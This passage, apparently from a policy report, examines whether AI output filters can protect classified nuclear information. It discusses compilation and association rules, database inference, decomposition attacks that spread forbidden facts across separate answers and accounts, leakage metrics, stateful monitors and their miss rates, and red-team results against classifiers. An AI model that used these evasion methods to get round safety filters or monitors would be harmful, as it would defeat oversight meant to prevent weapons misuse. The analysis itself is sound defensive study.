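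Publishing the answers would defeat the purpose of the secrecy. Publishing a general finding might be possible, because Frank could tell people in the 1960s that the Livermore experiment had succeeded without declassifying the rest. NNSA may have a good reason to be more cautious now, because announcing that a particular model had worked out a secret would tell people which model to ask, whereas Livermore's physicists did not answer questions from the public.

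Anthropic's published test scores can't substitute for such a finding, because the classifier could have received the same scores while monitoring a model that contained no information about nuclear weapons.

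## Why combinations of permitted answers are hard to filter

If a model puts a whole secret together in one answer, an output filter can examine it in a single text. But a user can also get the parts in separate answers and combine them, so that no single answer contains the secret. This is a problem even for a filter that makes no mistakes about individual texts.

### The problem in formal terms

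Let *F* be the set of facts that a model could give its users. Suppose that every fact in *F* is permitted on its own, but that certain sets of two or more facts are forbidden, meaning that nobody is allowed to obtain all the facts in any one of those sets. If the model puts a complete forbidden set into one answer, the filter can block that answer. Filtering is harder when a user asks for one fact at a time.

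A filter that checks only the current answer treats a fact the same way regardless of who is asking or what they have already learned. It therefore divides *F* into facts it allows and facts it blocks, and a user can eventually collect every fact it allows. The filter must either block at least one fact from every forbidden set, even though each fact in *F* is harmless alone, or let users collect some of those sets. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the problem remains even if the filter recognizes every fact perfectly.

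The filter's designer can choose which facts to block, and blocking one fact may keep users from completing several forbidden sets. Finding the fewest facts to block so that no set can be completed is a well-known hard problem in computer science, and the designer can't start on it without a list of the forbidden sets. For nuclear information, much of that list would be in classification guides that private developers can't read.

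### A surprise party

Nina turns 40 on Saturday, and her family is planning a surprise party. Her village runs a chatbot that has four relevant facts:

- somebody has booked the village hall for Saturday evening;
- the bakery is making a cake for 60 people;
- Nina's brother, who lives abroad, is flying in on Friday;
- Nina's husband has asked her to keep Saturday evening free.

The family doesn't mind if someone learns up to three of these facts, but anyone who learns all four will guess the secret. Four facts make 16 possible combinations, including the one with no facts, and 15 of them are harmless. If the filter blocks the hall booking, users can get only the eight combinations of the other three facts, so the filter blocks seven harmless combinations along with the forbidden one.

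Suppose 50 people ask about each fact during the week, and only Nina asks about all four. Whichever fact the filter blocks, it refuses Nina and 49 people who were no threat to the surprise. If only five people asked about the brother's flight, blocking that fact would refuse Nina and just four others.

The filter has to block more facts if Nina needs fewer clues. If any three facts would reveal the party, the filter has to block two, which leaves users with four of the 11 harmless combinations. In general, if any *k* out of *n* facts reveal the secret, the filter has to block *n* − *k* + 1 of them.

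Blocking the fourth fact would mean refusing 49 other people without saving the party, because Nina's husband has already told her that fact and she needs only the other three. To choose the right fact to block, the designer has to know what Nina has heard at home, and the chatbot has no access to that.

### Association and compilation in classification law

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, unclassified nuclear facts can become classified together in two ways. A derivative classifier may classify a document by association if two or more different facts, "combined in a specific way", result in a classified statement. Compilation usually involves many similar pieces of information, whose "selection, arrangement, or completeness" may add enough value to justify classification. Nina's party would be an association, while a complete list of its 60 guests would be closer to a compilation.

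The regulation gives reviewers less freedom with compilations. A derivative classifier may classify a compilation of Restricted Data only if a classification guide has a topic that covers it. Otherwise, the Director of DOE's Office of Classification must decide. DOE also requires a review of any document that takes potentially classified information from the open literature.

The marking rules would make it harder to train a filter on official documents. If an agency marks a document paragraph by paragraph, it must give every paragraph involved in an association the classification of the whole combination. A filter trained on those paragraphs would learn to block text that is harmless alone. Agencies never mark the individual parts of a document classified by compilation, so those documents have no labelled paragraphs to train on.

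Obama's order allows a compilation of National Security Information to be classified only if it reveals an association that the individual items don't reveal and that association meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.

Not all specialists think officials should ever classify a collection of unclassified facts. Quist argued against the practice in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, another chapter of his history, which had appeared in similar form as a 1992 article. He started from a rule in several DOE guides, sometimes called the keystone principle, that officials must not divide classified information so that every component is unclassified. If they cut a secret photograph into puzzle pieces, at least one piece has to stay secret. The formal argument leads to the same conclusion, with the same drawback that the withheld piece may look harmless.

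Quist also argued that because releasing one unclassified item does no damage to national security, releasing any number of them does none. But this works only if the damage from a set of facts is the sum of the damage from each fact, and Nina's party shows that it needn't be. The argument is better as a criticism of how officials classify individual items. If an adversary can use the last fact to complete a secret, releasing that fact does cause damage, and officials were wrong to call it unclassified.

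Quist made an exception for compilers who add something of substance, for example by using expert judgment to select the reliable data from what has been published. The editor of a technical handbook does this, but a clerk who copies land records onto a map doesn't. The current regulation is partly consistent with his view, because "selection" can involve expertise, but "completeness" often doesn't, since a patient clerk can produce a complete list.

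Courts have been more willing than Quist to let the government withhold collections. In 1978 a federal judge allowed the National Security Council to withhold a list of its study and decision memoranda, including the unclassified titles. Officials said the chronological list would show other countries what concerned the United States and when. The judge left open whether someone could later obtain the unclassified titles in scrambled order, so the chronology seems to have mattered a good deal.

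In *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982), a newspaper reporter asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the Army's major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. The trial court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, and pointed out that different people could have requested them one unit at a time. The Army replied that it would have noticed such an attempt "at a very early stage".

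The appeals court sided with the Army. It accepted that the complete set was sensitive, but it also relied heavily on generals' statements that the Army had always treated the information as classified. By then the Army had changed its regulation to make even a single unit's rating Confidential, having decided that protecting the set meant withholding the individual items. A filter with no memory of earlier answers would have to do the same.

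### What a reviewer has to judge

To apply these rules, a reviewer has to work out what a reader could conclude from the whole document, decide whether that conclusion is secret, and check that no part of the document already reveals it. The result depends on the reader, since a list of dates might mean a great deal to an intelligence analyst but nothing to a tourist.

Quist says reviewers should always assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related information that has been released. To do this, a reviewer has to know the open literature almost as well as such a reader would.

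The judgment is harder still when it depends on quantity. Quist describes a case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 locations is classified. It is unclear whether a reviewer should classify a list of 23 silos, or of 499. Some guides have used the phrase "substantially complete", which could mean 75 percent or 99 percent. If an official set the limit so that any 400 locations were secret, a filter that checked one answer at a time would have to block 101 of the 500 to keep users from collecting 400. Quist adds that a derivative classifier who picks the number is making an original classification decision, which derivative classifiers have no authority to make. The current rule avoids this problem by requiring a guide topic or a decision by the Director.

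Government reviewers have an advantage over output filters because they usually see the whole document. DOE has not traditionally marked Restricted Data paragraph by paragraph, partly because a paragraph's classification can depend on the other paragraphs. A filter that judges each answer separately ignores the same kind of dependence between answers. A conversation is also harder to review than a report because it has no fixed end, and the next question may supply the missing part.

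### Lessons from database security

Database researchers have studied the same problem since at least the 1970s. Some government databases, called multilevel databases, hold records at several levels of secrecy and show each user only what their clearance allows. In *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues distinguished two difficulties with these systems. Inference occurs when a user works out higher-level information from the lower-level data they can see. Aggregation occurs when officials treat a collection of data as more secret than any item in it.

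They divided aggregation further into data association, which links different kinds of data, and cardinal aggregation, which involves many items of the same kind. In a data association, an employee's name and a salary figure may each be harmless while the link between them is sensitive. This closely resembles association in DOE's regulation. The list of silos would be a cardinal aggregation, which resembles compilation.

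Designers can control data association fairly well, for example by storing names and salaries at a low classification level and the table that links them at a high one. For cardinal aggregation, Ashby and colleagues found that effective controls were still a research problem. Neither result helps a language model's developer much. A model doesn't store the link between two facts in a separate table that the developer could restrict, and it may be able to work out the link when asked.

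Much of the database research also assumed that users draw inferences only from what is in the database (the "closed-world assumption"). Ashby and colleagues warned that real adversaries also use common knowledge and specialist knowledge of the subject. Nina, for example, can draw on her conversation with her husband, which the chatbot has no record of.

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton had already included outside knowledge in their model in *Secure Databases* (1979). Each user has a KNOWN set, which holds everything the user has learned from any source and grows with each query, and an UNKNOWN set, which holds what the user must not learn. The database is compromised once the two sets share an element. So whether the system should answer a query depends on what the user has already learned as well as on the query.

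They illustrated this with nine imaginary political donors. The database returned only totals, such as the amount the steel industry or the Republican donors had contributed. But the 12 available totals were enough to calculate exactly what each donor gave.

They then asked how many queries a user would need. In their model, each query returns the sum of exactly *k* entries, no two queries may share more than *r* entries, and the user knows *l* entries in advance. To work out a new entry, the user needs at least

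1 + (*k* − *l* − 1)/*r*

queries. If each query covers ten entries and any two may share only one, a user who starts with no knowledge needs at least ten queries. A user who already knows four entries may need only six. If any two queries may share three entries, the minimum for a user with no knowledge falls to four.

Database operators can use this to keep a database safe by limiting the number of queries and how much they overlap. With ten entries per query and an overlap of one, a user who starts with no knowledge can't work out any entry in a database of fewer than 55, however many queries they make. But this requires counting the entries in each query. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much two explanations of reactor physics overlap, and a developer doesn't know *l*, the amount a user already knows, for any of its users.

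Checking a user's history is easier if the operator knows which combinations to look for. If Nina's family gives the chatbot a list of the four facts, the program can record each one she receives and refuse to give her the last. This takes little computation and doesn't affect the other people who ask, although Nina might learn something from the refusal. If nobody knows which combinations are dangerous, the program has to search for them. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the total number of groups of all sizes has 31 digits. No program could check them all, so it would need some way to guess which ones to check.

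A security course at the University of Waterloo teaches that keeping a history of each user's queries takes a lot of resources and fails if users collude. It also teaches that people can combine information outside the database by talking to each other. The trial judge in the Army case had noticed the same problem with paper requests.

### Composition in language models

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues gave an early version of this argument for language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They started from the principle that the meaning of a complex text depends on the meanings of its parts and on the structure that joins them. A forbidden text can therefore consist of permitted parts in a particular structure. If a user gets each part in a separate conversation, a filter that checks individual texts can confirm that each part is permitted but can't detect the structure.

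A developer can't solve this by forbidding the parts, because any text can be broken into smaller parts, down to single letters, which a useful model has to be allowed to write. The argument applies to any filter that checks texts one at a time, whether it looks for meanings or particular words. The same paper argues separately that programs can't reliably recognize forbidden meanings.

Taken literally, the example of the letters doesn't show that someone could learn a secret from the model, because anyone who knows how to arrange the letters already knows the secret. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledged this and thought the practical risk would have to be assessed case by case. The danger is greatest when it is easy to find out how to combine the parts but hard to produce the parts themselves.

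For nuclear information, knowing which facts matter may often be harder than finding them, as it was for the Livermore physicists and the Princeton student. A model could therefore help such a person most by explaining which facts to combine, and it could do so in a single answer that a filter can read. Blocking that explanation may also disrupt other users least, because far fewer people need it than need the textbook facts. But the filter would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary explanation of how the ideas in a field of physics are related.

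Glukhov and colleagues did not study what they called global filters, which take several sources of information into account, but they expected them to have the same weakness. They also considered a service that gives only answers from a fixed, approved list. Its developer could in principle check every combination of answers in advance, but there might be too many to check in practice, and the model would become little more than a large lookup table. They recommended using methods from computer security instead, such as giving trusted users more access than others.

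### Measuring leakage over many answers

The formal argument treats a secret as something a person either has or lacks. In practice a series of answers may only make somebody more confident in the right conclusion. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a measure for this. If *p*₀ is the probability that a person gives to the correct forbidden answer before using the model, and *p* is the probability afterwards, the leakage is

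*p* log(*p*/*p*₀).

For a person with four options and no knowledge of which is right, *p*₀ is 0.25. Using natural logarithms, answers that raise the person's confidence to 0.5 leak about 0.35, and answers that raise it to 0.9 leak about 1.15. Multiplying by *p* keeps the measure small for someone who is still almost certainly wrong. Going from 0.001 to 0.009 is the same ninefold increase as going from 0.1 to 0.9, but it leaks a hundredth as much.

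Tests of the measure used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry, with an existing safety classifier as the filter. A typical series had six exchanges, and the filter raised an average of 0.03 to 0.34 flags per series, depending on the subject and on the model asking the questions. The answers still moved the questioner toward the correct conclusion. The results show that a low number of flags is poor evidence that little has leaked, but they don't show how much a person could learn about a real weapon, because the tests used small models answering test questions.

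Glukhov and colleagues also proved that if a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from each answer below *ε*, then *k* answers leak at most *kε* in total, plus a term for how the answers depend on each other. Their example of such a safeguard sometimes returns a blank instead of the real answer. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 0.5, and the developer wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.5 in total. Ignoring the extra term, each answer may leak only 0.05 on average, so the service can give the real answer only one time in ten.

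That would make the service nearly useless for any question it covers. Glukhov and colleagues proved that every safeguard with this kind of guarantee makes a service somewhat less useful to honest users, and the loss tends to be greater when what they want to know is close to what is forbidden. A nuclear engineer might have to find another service, while a poet would hardly be affected.

The guarantee is also difficult to apply to Restricted Data. To calculate the leakage, a developer needs the correct forbidden answers and an estimate of what users already believed, and it usually has neither. It also needs a limit on *k*, which is hard to set if people can open new accounts or get friends to help.

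### Watching conversations and accounts

More recent defences search a user's history for suspicious patterns without guaranteeing a limit on leakage. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compares two such defences. One examines only the user's most recent queries, so it misses older ones. The other keeps a small store of the most suspicious queries from the user's whole history, and it detected harmful users better even when most of their queries were harmless.

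Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, went further and compared requests from different accounts. Their system gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group accumulates enough suspicious material, or a single request looks suspicious enough, a language model checks whether the most relevant requests, taken together, belong to one harmful project. Few requests need this last step, so about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

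They tested it on cybersecurity tasks that an attacker had divided among accounts, hidden in simulated ordinary traffic:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmful projects detected | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
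| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The wider monitor was clearly better, but it still missed about a third of the projects in the larger test. A false positive rate of 1.47 percent means refusing about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations. Attempts to assemble nuclear secrets are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, so a real service would refuse far more innocent people for each project it stopped. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

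The monitor would probably do worse at enforcing the born-classified rule. It works when the parts of a project resemble each other and each looks slightly suspicious, but the facts in a nuclear association could come from different fields, and an honest student's questions about them might not look suspicious.

Monitoring everyone also can't establish for certain which users are working together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that requests and account labels alone cannot show whether separate accounts share their answers. A service could learn more by checking its users' identities, but this would reduce their privacy and disadvantage people who can't or won't identify themselves.

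### How much a filter should watch

Each wider scope catches combinations that a narrower one misses, and requires the service to keep more information about its users.

| What the filter watches | What it can catch | What it costs in privacy | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | A combination that the model puts together itself | Little, because the service doesn't have to keep the text | Earlier answers |
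| One conversation | Parts that a user collects in one sitting | The service keeps the text for as long as the conversation lasts | The user's other conversations |
| One account | Parts that a user collects over months or years | A long record of what each person has asked and learned | The user's other accounts and their friends' accounts |
| All users | Related requests from different accounts | The service compares everyone's conversations, almost all of them innocent | Whether the people behind the accounts share answers |

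Monitoring a whole conversation seems worthwhile for most services, because the model usually already has the earlier messages. Monitoring an account across conversations is harder to justify for secrecy than for catching misuse. A developer looking for dangerous people can reasonably delete old, harmless conversations. But Restricted Data does not expire, so a fact a user learned five years ago still counts toward a forbidden combination. To enforce the rule strictly, the service would have to keep a record of what every physics student had learned for as long as the information stayed secret.

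Even then, no scope includes what users have read in books, heard from colleagues or learned from another company's model, so the developer has to make an assumption about what they already know. If it assumes they know nothing beyond what is in scope, it will let the last missing fact through to anyone who found the others in a library.

The opposite assumption is that the reader is Quist's expert, who already knows every public fact. A model can tell this reader something new only by selecting and combining those facts. It would often do that within a single answer, where even the simplest filter could look for it. This is probably the best assumption for secrets made entirely from public sources, but most users are not experts. A beginner may learn a great deal from 50 separate answers that would have told the expert nothing new.

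## What a refusal can reveal

When the village chatbot refuses to tell Nina the last fact about Saturday, she may guess that her family is hiding something. People who know nuclear secrets face the same problem when someone asks them about a rumor, and DOE has a rule for handling it.

### The no-comment policy

The Code of Federal Regulations forbids anyone with access to Restricted Data to confirm or expand on its classification status or technical accuracy when it appears in the open literature. The rule also covers published information that the person only suspects is Restricted Data. The stated reason is that a comment can do more damage than silence by confirming where the information is, that it is classified, or that it is correct. If someone has read five conflicting accounts of a secret, an official who confirms one tells them which to believe.

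The Department of Energy (DOE) explains this no-comment policy in bulletin GEN-16, *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014). It defines a comment as "any activity" that would let an unauthorized person locate classified information or confirm its status or accuracy, so an action can count as a comment even if the employee says nothing. For example, employees may collect public articles about nuclear weapons, but they may not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information, because the selection would show which ones do. They may not write in the margin of a public article that a passage is accurate. They also may not tell outsiders, except the person who submitted the document, that DOE is reviewing it for classification.

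In a memo accompanying the bulletin, the Office of Classification applied the same reasoning to computers. An employee who has read a classified document online without saving, forwarding or improperly printing it doesn't need to have the computer cleaned, because cleaning it might draw attention to the document.

The bulletin also warns employees about the words "no comment". An employee giving a public talk may discuss a specific fact if they know it is unclassified. But if they answer every question they are allowed to and say "no comment" to the rest, the audience can work out which subjects contain secrets. The Department of Energy therefore suggests a reply such as "We do not comment on this type of information" for any question in a classified subject area, such as yields or stockpile locations. An employee who follows this advice will sometimes withhold facts that the public is entitled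 to know.

### How the government vouched for Morland

In 1979, *The Progressive* asked DOE to check Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. DOE could have declined to comment, but the government sued to stop publication. To get an injunction, it had to convince a judge that publication would be dangerous. An article full of mistakes would have been much less dangerous, so the government had a strong reason to tell the court that Morland was right.

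Two of the government's experts publicly swore to statements about the article. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, said that Morland had correctly described the basic principles in general terms, and Jack Rosengren, a weapons expert who advised DOE, said that the article went far beyond any other publication. Before that, readers would have had little more than a freelance writer's word that the article was accurate.

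On April 25, 1979, four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn to ask for a congressional investigation. They complained that the government had itself released classified information by confirming in affidavits that Morland's account was substantially correct. DOE classified the letter, but newspapers printed it anyway. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, DOE declassified the letter on March 19, 1980, the day before a subcommittee hearing on the case. By then Duane Sewell, the DOE official who had handled the article, had said the department was no longer trying to control the letter.

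Classifying the letter probably made matters worse, because anyone who had read it in a newspaper now had a reason to think the scientists were right about what the affidavits revealed.

The committee asked why the government had dropped its no-comment policy and "authenticate[d]" Morland's work by trying to suppress it. It called the release of the Brown and Rosengren affidavits a serious security breach and thought DOE should have marked them Secret Restricted Data, as it had many other filings. Sewell had written in October 1979 that DOE and the Justice Department considered Rosengren's affidavit unclassified. That may answer the legal complaint, but readers could learn the same thing from the affidavit however it was marked. Filing it in secret would have only partly helped, because the lawsuit alone showed that officials took the article seriously.

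DOE's critics also thought it applied the rules unevenly. In December 1979 the Livermore laboratory began investigating Hugh DeWitt, one of its physicists, partly over classified information in an affidavit he wrote for the case. The Argonne scientists had warned in their letter against letting individuals "selectively classify and declassify" information to influence public debate.

In the Knopf case, which Judge Warren cited, the appeals court explained why it matters who confirms a secret. Readers know that a report from an uncertain source may be wrong, but they tend to believe an official who is in a position to know. A stranger who repeats the report doesn't make it more credible. The court could also imagine information so widely known and believed that even official confirmation would add nothing.

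If a filter's developer has seen only public material, a refusal shows what the developer considers sensitive, and that judgment may be wrong. If people with access to the secrets have corrected the filter's decisions, a refusal is more like an official's "no comment".

### Why a precise filter gives more away

The formula for the share of flags that are correct also measures how much a refusal reveals. Suppose Nina asks the chatbot whether anyone is planning a party for her, and it refuses to answer. The formula gives the probability she should then assign to a party, where *b* is now the probability she assigned before asking, *d* is the chance that the chatbot refuses if there is a party, and *f* is the chance that it refuses if there isn't.

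Nina initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a party. If the chatbot refuses 95 percent of the time when there is a party and 1 percent of the time when there isn't, a refusal raises her estimate to 91 percent. If it refuses 90 percent of the time when there isn't a party, and still 95 percent when there is, a refusal raises her estimate only to 10.5 percent.

A developer normally wants this number to be high, because it means most refusals are justified. But a high number is bad for secrecy, because users learn a great deal from each refusal. The filter's false positives protect the secret by giving users an innocent explanation for a refusal, but they also deny answers to people with legitimate questions. To keep Nina's estimate at or below 20 percent after a refusal, the chatbot would have to refuse about 42 percent of the time when there was no party.

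An answer is informative too. When the precise chatbot does reply, Nina can lower her estimate to about half a percent.

What a nuclear filter reveals also depends on which guesses it blocks. A filter that refuses both correct and incorrect accounts of a subject reveals only that the subject is sensitive. Refusing only the correct account is much worse, because it shows users which account is correct. A developer without access to secrets can't deliberately build a filter that does this. But DOE's definition of a comment covers both disclosures, since it includes confirming either that information is classified or that it is accurate.

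### Refusals in databases

Researchers found the same problem in databases like the one with the nine donors, which answer questions about groups but not about individuals. A program called an auditor checks each new query together with the earlier ones and denies it if the answer would expose somebody's data.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim that can be put in terms of salaries. Three employees earn a total of $15,000 a month. A user asks for the total, and the auditor allows it. The user then asks for the highest salary, and the auditor refuses.

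If the highest salary were 8, the answer would not expose anyone's salary, because the user wouldn't know who earned the 8 or how the other two divided the remaining 7. The same is true of any highest salary above 5. The answer would expose individual salaries only if all three employees earned exactly 5, so a user who is refused an answer can infer what everyone earns.

In another of Nissim's examples, each entry is between 0 and 100, and the auditor must stop users from learning any entry to within 1. It refuses to give the total of the first two entries, which it would do only if both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then gives the total of the second and third entries, which is 50. The second entry can't be close to 100, so the first two are between 0 and 1 and the third is between 49 and 50. Systems that record what each user has learned, such as those that look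 for dangerous combinations of answers, would therefore have to record their refusals too.

The thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy* reports that earlier researchers had overlooked what a refusal can reveal. An attacker could have used some of their auditors to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

The remedy is to decide whether to answer each query without looking at the hidden data. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) calls this simulatable auditing. The auditor uses only the earlier queries, its answers to them and the new query. It considers every set of data consistent with those answers, and refuses if answering would expose somebody in any of them. The user has the same information and could work out the decision in advance, so a refusal reveals nothing about the actual data.

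In the salary example, a simulatable auditor would always refuse to give the highest salary after giving the total, because all three salaries might be 5. It would refuse even if they were 3, 4 and 8, when the answer would do no harm.

An auditor has to refuse more queries when each entry has only a few possible values. If every entry is either 0 or 1, the total for any group exposes all its members when they are all 1. An auditor that allows for every possible set of values would therefore refuse every total from the start. Shmatikov notes that this gives designers a reason to have the auditor check the actual values, but its refusals can then leak them. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes another mechanism that avoids such leaks and can handle a mix of totals, maximums and other queries.

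Output filters don't fit this remedy well. A simulatable filter can use only what the user already has, such as the question, the earlier conversation and any published rules, but an output filter examines an answer the user hasn't seen yet. A developer could check only the questions, but the filter would miss a secret the model inferred in reply to an innocent question.

The comparison is imperfect because a database auditor has the hidden values, while a private developer's filter usually doesn't have the secrets it is meant to protect. Database designers can also protect people by adding small random errors to answers. An economist can work with a slightly inaccurate average salary, but a slightly inaccurate statement about a reactor could mislead an engineer or a worried resident nearby.

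### Refusing by broad topic

The closest equivalent to DOE's advice is to refuse every question in a sensitive subject area, whether or not the answer is secret. If the developer takes the areas from the published regulation and tells users what they are, a refusal reveals little except that the question falls in one of them. The developer shouldn't draw an area around a particular secret, since the boundary could then reveal it.

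This remedy blocks a lot of lawful speech. DOE uses yields as an example of a subject on which employees might decline to comment, and it presumes that the yields of specific weapons are Restricted Data. But the Code of Federal Regulations lists the date, place and approximate yield of each American nuclear test as presumed unclassified. A filter that refused every question about yields would turn away a historian of the tests or someone who grew up near a test site. A filter that refused every question about weapons plants would block questions about the types of waste the plants produced, which are also presumed unclassified.

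The developer could allow exceptions for history, safety and the environment. DOE's bulletin recognizes that safety or public health may sometimes require officials to discuss documents containing classified information. But each exception makes the broad filter more precise, so the remaining refusals reveal more.

Refusing by topic therefore makes most sense for a small subject that few people have innocent questions about, but Restricted Data covers much more than that.

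### Flagging without telling the user

If a system silently flags an answer instead of blocking it, the user gets no refusal to interpret. Database researchers call the equivalent practice offline auditing. A program looks for breaches after the database has answered, when the user already has the information.

DOE accepts this drawback when a secret is already in print. Employees who come across one report it through official channels and say nothing in public. Silence is reasonable because the information is already available and a reaction would only draw attention to it. Silence is harder to justify when a model has just pieced the secret together, since the user may be the first person outside the government to see it.

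The developer also has to avoid reacting visibly after an answer is given. If it closes an account shortly after one particular answer, the user can treat the closure as a late refusal.

The filter's records are another risk. A precise filter would fill its log with the answers most likely to contain secrets, already separated from millions of harmless ones. DOE forbids its own employees to make such a selection from public articles. That instruction doesn't apply to a private developer without access to classified information, but the developer's log would be just as useful to a thief. Keeping fewer records for less time would reduce the danger but also make it harder for reviewers to recognize a pattern.

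### Using only unclassified indicators

A developer can also build the filter entirely from unclassified warning signs, so that a refusal can't disclose a secret the developer never had. If the developer uses only public information, someone else could in principle reproduce the filter's decisions without access to any secrets, much as a user can predict the decisions of a simulatable auditor.

This protection is incomplete. A filter that combines thousands of public clues could still save users work by showing them which subjects to take seriously. Officials' lists may also reflect what they know even if every item is unclassified, just as a selection of public articles can. NNSA's indicators carry some of this risk, although signs of weapons development reveal less than a list of secret facts would.

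The main drawback of such a filter is that it misses classified details that look like ordinary engineering. These misses matter more for enforcing the Atomic Energy Act than for keeping a model from helping weapons programs. Experts with access to the secrets could correct them, but each correction would also make the filter's refusals a better guide to what is secret.

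## Whether anyone can verify that a filter works

Experts can correct a filter's misses only if they can find them. A developer who says a filter works may mean that it scored well on test questions, that skilled people tried to get past it and mostly failed, or that someone has proved it can't make a mistake. The public evidence for the nuclear classifier is almost entirely test scores. Filters for chemical and biological weapons have also been tested against determined attackers. Nobody has proved that a filter of this kind makes no mistakes, and there are mathematical reasons to doubt that anyone will.

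### What the nuclear scores show

Anthropic did not say how many of its invented test prompts were concerning, but the mix follows from the scores it published: 94.8 percent detection, no false positives and 96.2 percent accuracy overall. Let *s* be the share of prompts that were concerning. The classifier was right about 94.8 percent of those and about all the others, so

0.948*s* + (1 − *s*) = 0.962.

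This gives *s* = 0.038/0.052, so about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. FedScoop put the number of prompts at more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. These are estimates, since rounding in the published percentages alone would allow a concerning share from 71 to 75 percent.

The test used too few prompts to measure the classifier's error rates precisely. If the concerning prompts were a random sample of concerning conversations, the true detection rate would probably be between 91 and 97 percent. The test produced no false positives, but the true false positive rate could still be a few percent. When *n* trials produce no errors, statisticians often use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the true error rate. For 81 harmless prompts, that bound is about 3.7 percent. A classifier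 that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would produce no false positives in a test of this size about one time in 20.

Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But about 81 invented prompts are weak evidence for that, and the classifier later flagged harmless conversations about the news.

Treating the 219 prompts as a random sample probably also overstates how much information they provide, because Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples and many are likely to be similar. The published scores will be too high if Anthropic calculated them on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier. It did not say whether it had kept some fresh prompts for the final test.

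### Ten conversations in a million

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but almost no conversations in ordinary traffic are. Suppose that 10 conversations in a million are concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest, a much lower rate than the test could establish. It would flag 9 or 10 concerning conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 1 percent of its flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 3.7 percent, it would flag about 37,000 harmless conversations. For half its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag at most about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

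A developer can check for error rates this low because it has plenty of harmless conversations. By the same rule of thumb, 3,000 conversations without a flag would support a rate below 0.1 percent, and 300,000 would support a rate below one in 100,000. The developer needs almost no labels for this, because nearly every flag is a false alarm when concerning conversations are very rare. The share of all traffic that the classifier flags is therefore close to its false positive rate.

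A filter's detection rate is hard to measure on real conversations. If 10 in every million conversations were concerning, reviewers would have to read about 22 million, including all those the classifier had not flagged, to find 219 concerning ones. Developers therefore invent examples or pay people to attack the filter.

Even a perfect score would not show that the filter was running, as the gap that Constantin reported in Anthropic's biology safeguards illustrates.

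### Tests by determined attackers

Developers pay red-teamers to keep trying to get past a filter because people adapt when they are blocked, unlike invented test prompts. The most detailed published results concern filters that block answers about chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get a protected model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50 hours.

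Whether this is a good result depends on what the filter is for. Anthropic assumed that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so it was most concerned about methods that worked on nearly every question. Four people succeeded by that measure. Under a secrecy rule, however, a single answer containing Restricted Data is a breach. If the first question had been about a nuclear secret, 339 people would have obtained it.

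*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests of four later systems. Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with what an unprotected model would write. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single method produced at least half as much detail as the unprotected model on more than five questions.

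| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter that sends suspicious exchanges to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| The same arrangement, with a first check that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

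Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system, and none found a method that answered all eight questions in that much detail.

The newest system is probably better than the oldest, but one vulnerability is too few to be sure. If the newest system had been as weak as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although red-teamers learn from their failures.

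The result also depends on who does the testing. Paid participants found no method that got the third system in the table to answer every question. Experts outside the payment program found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the government institute's experts had found a widely applicable way around the safeguards of every system they had tested. But the work was getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get answers to harmful biology questions rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute found much less progress outside biology, so a company's nuclear filter may not be as strong as its biological one.

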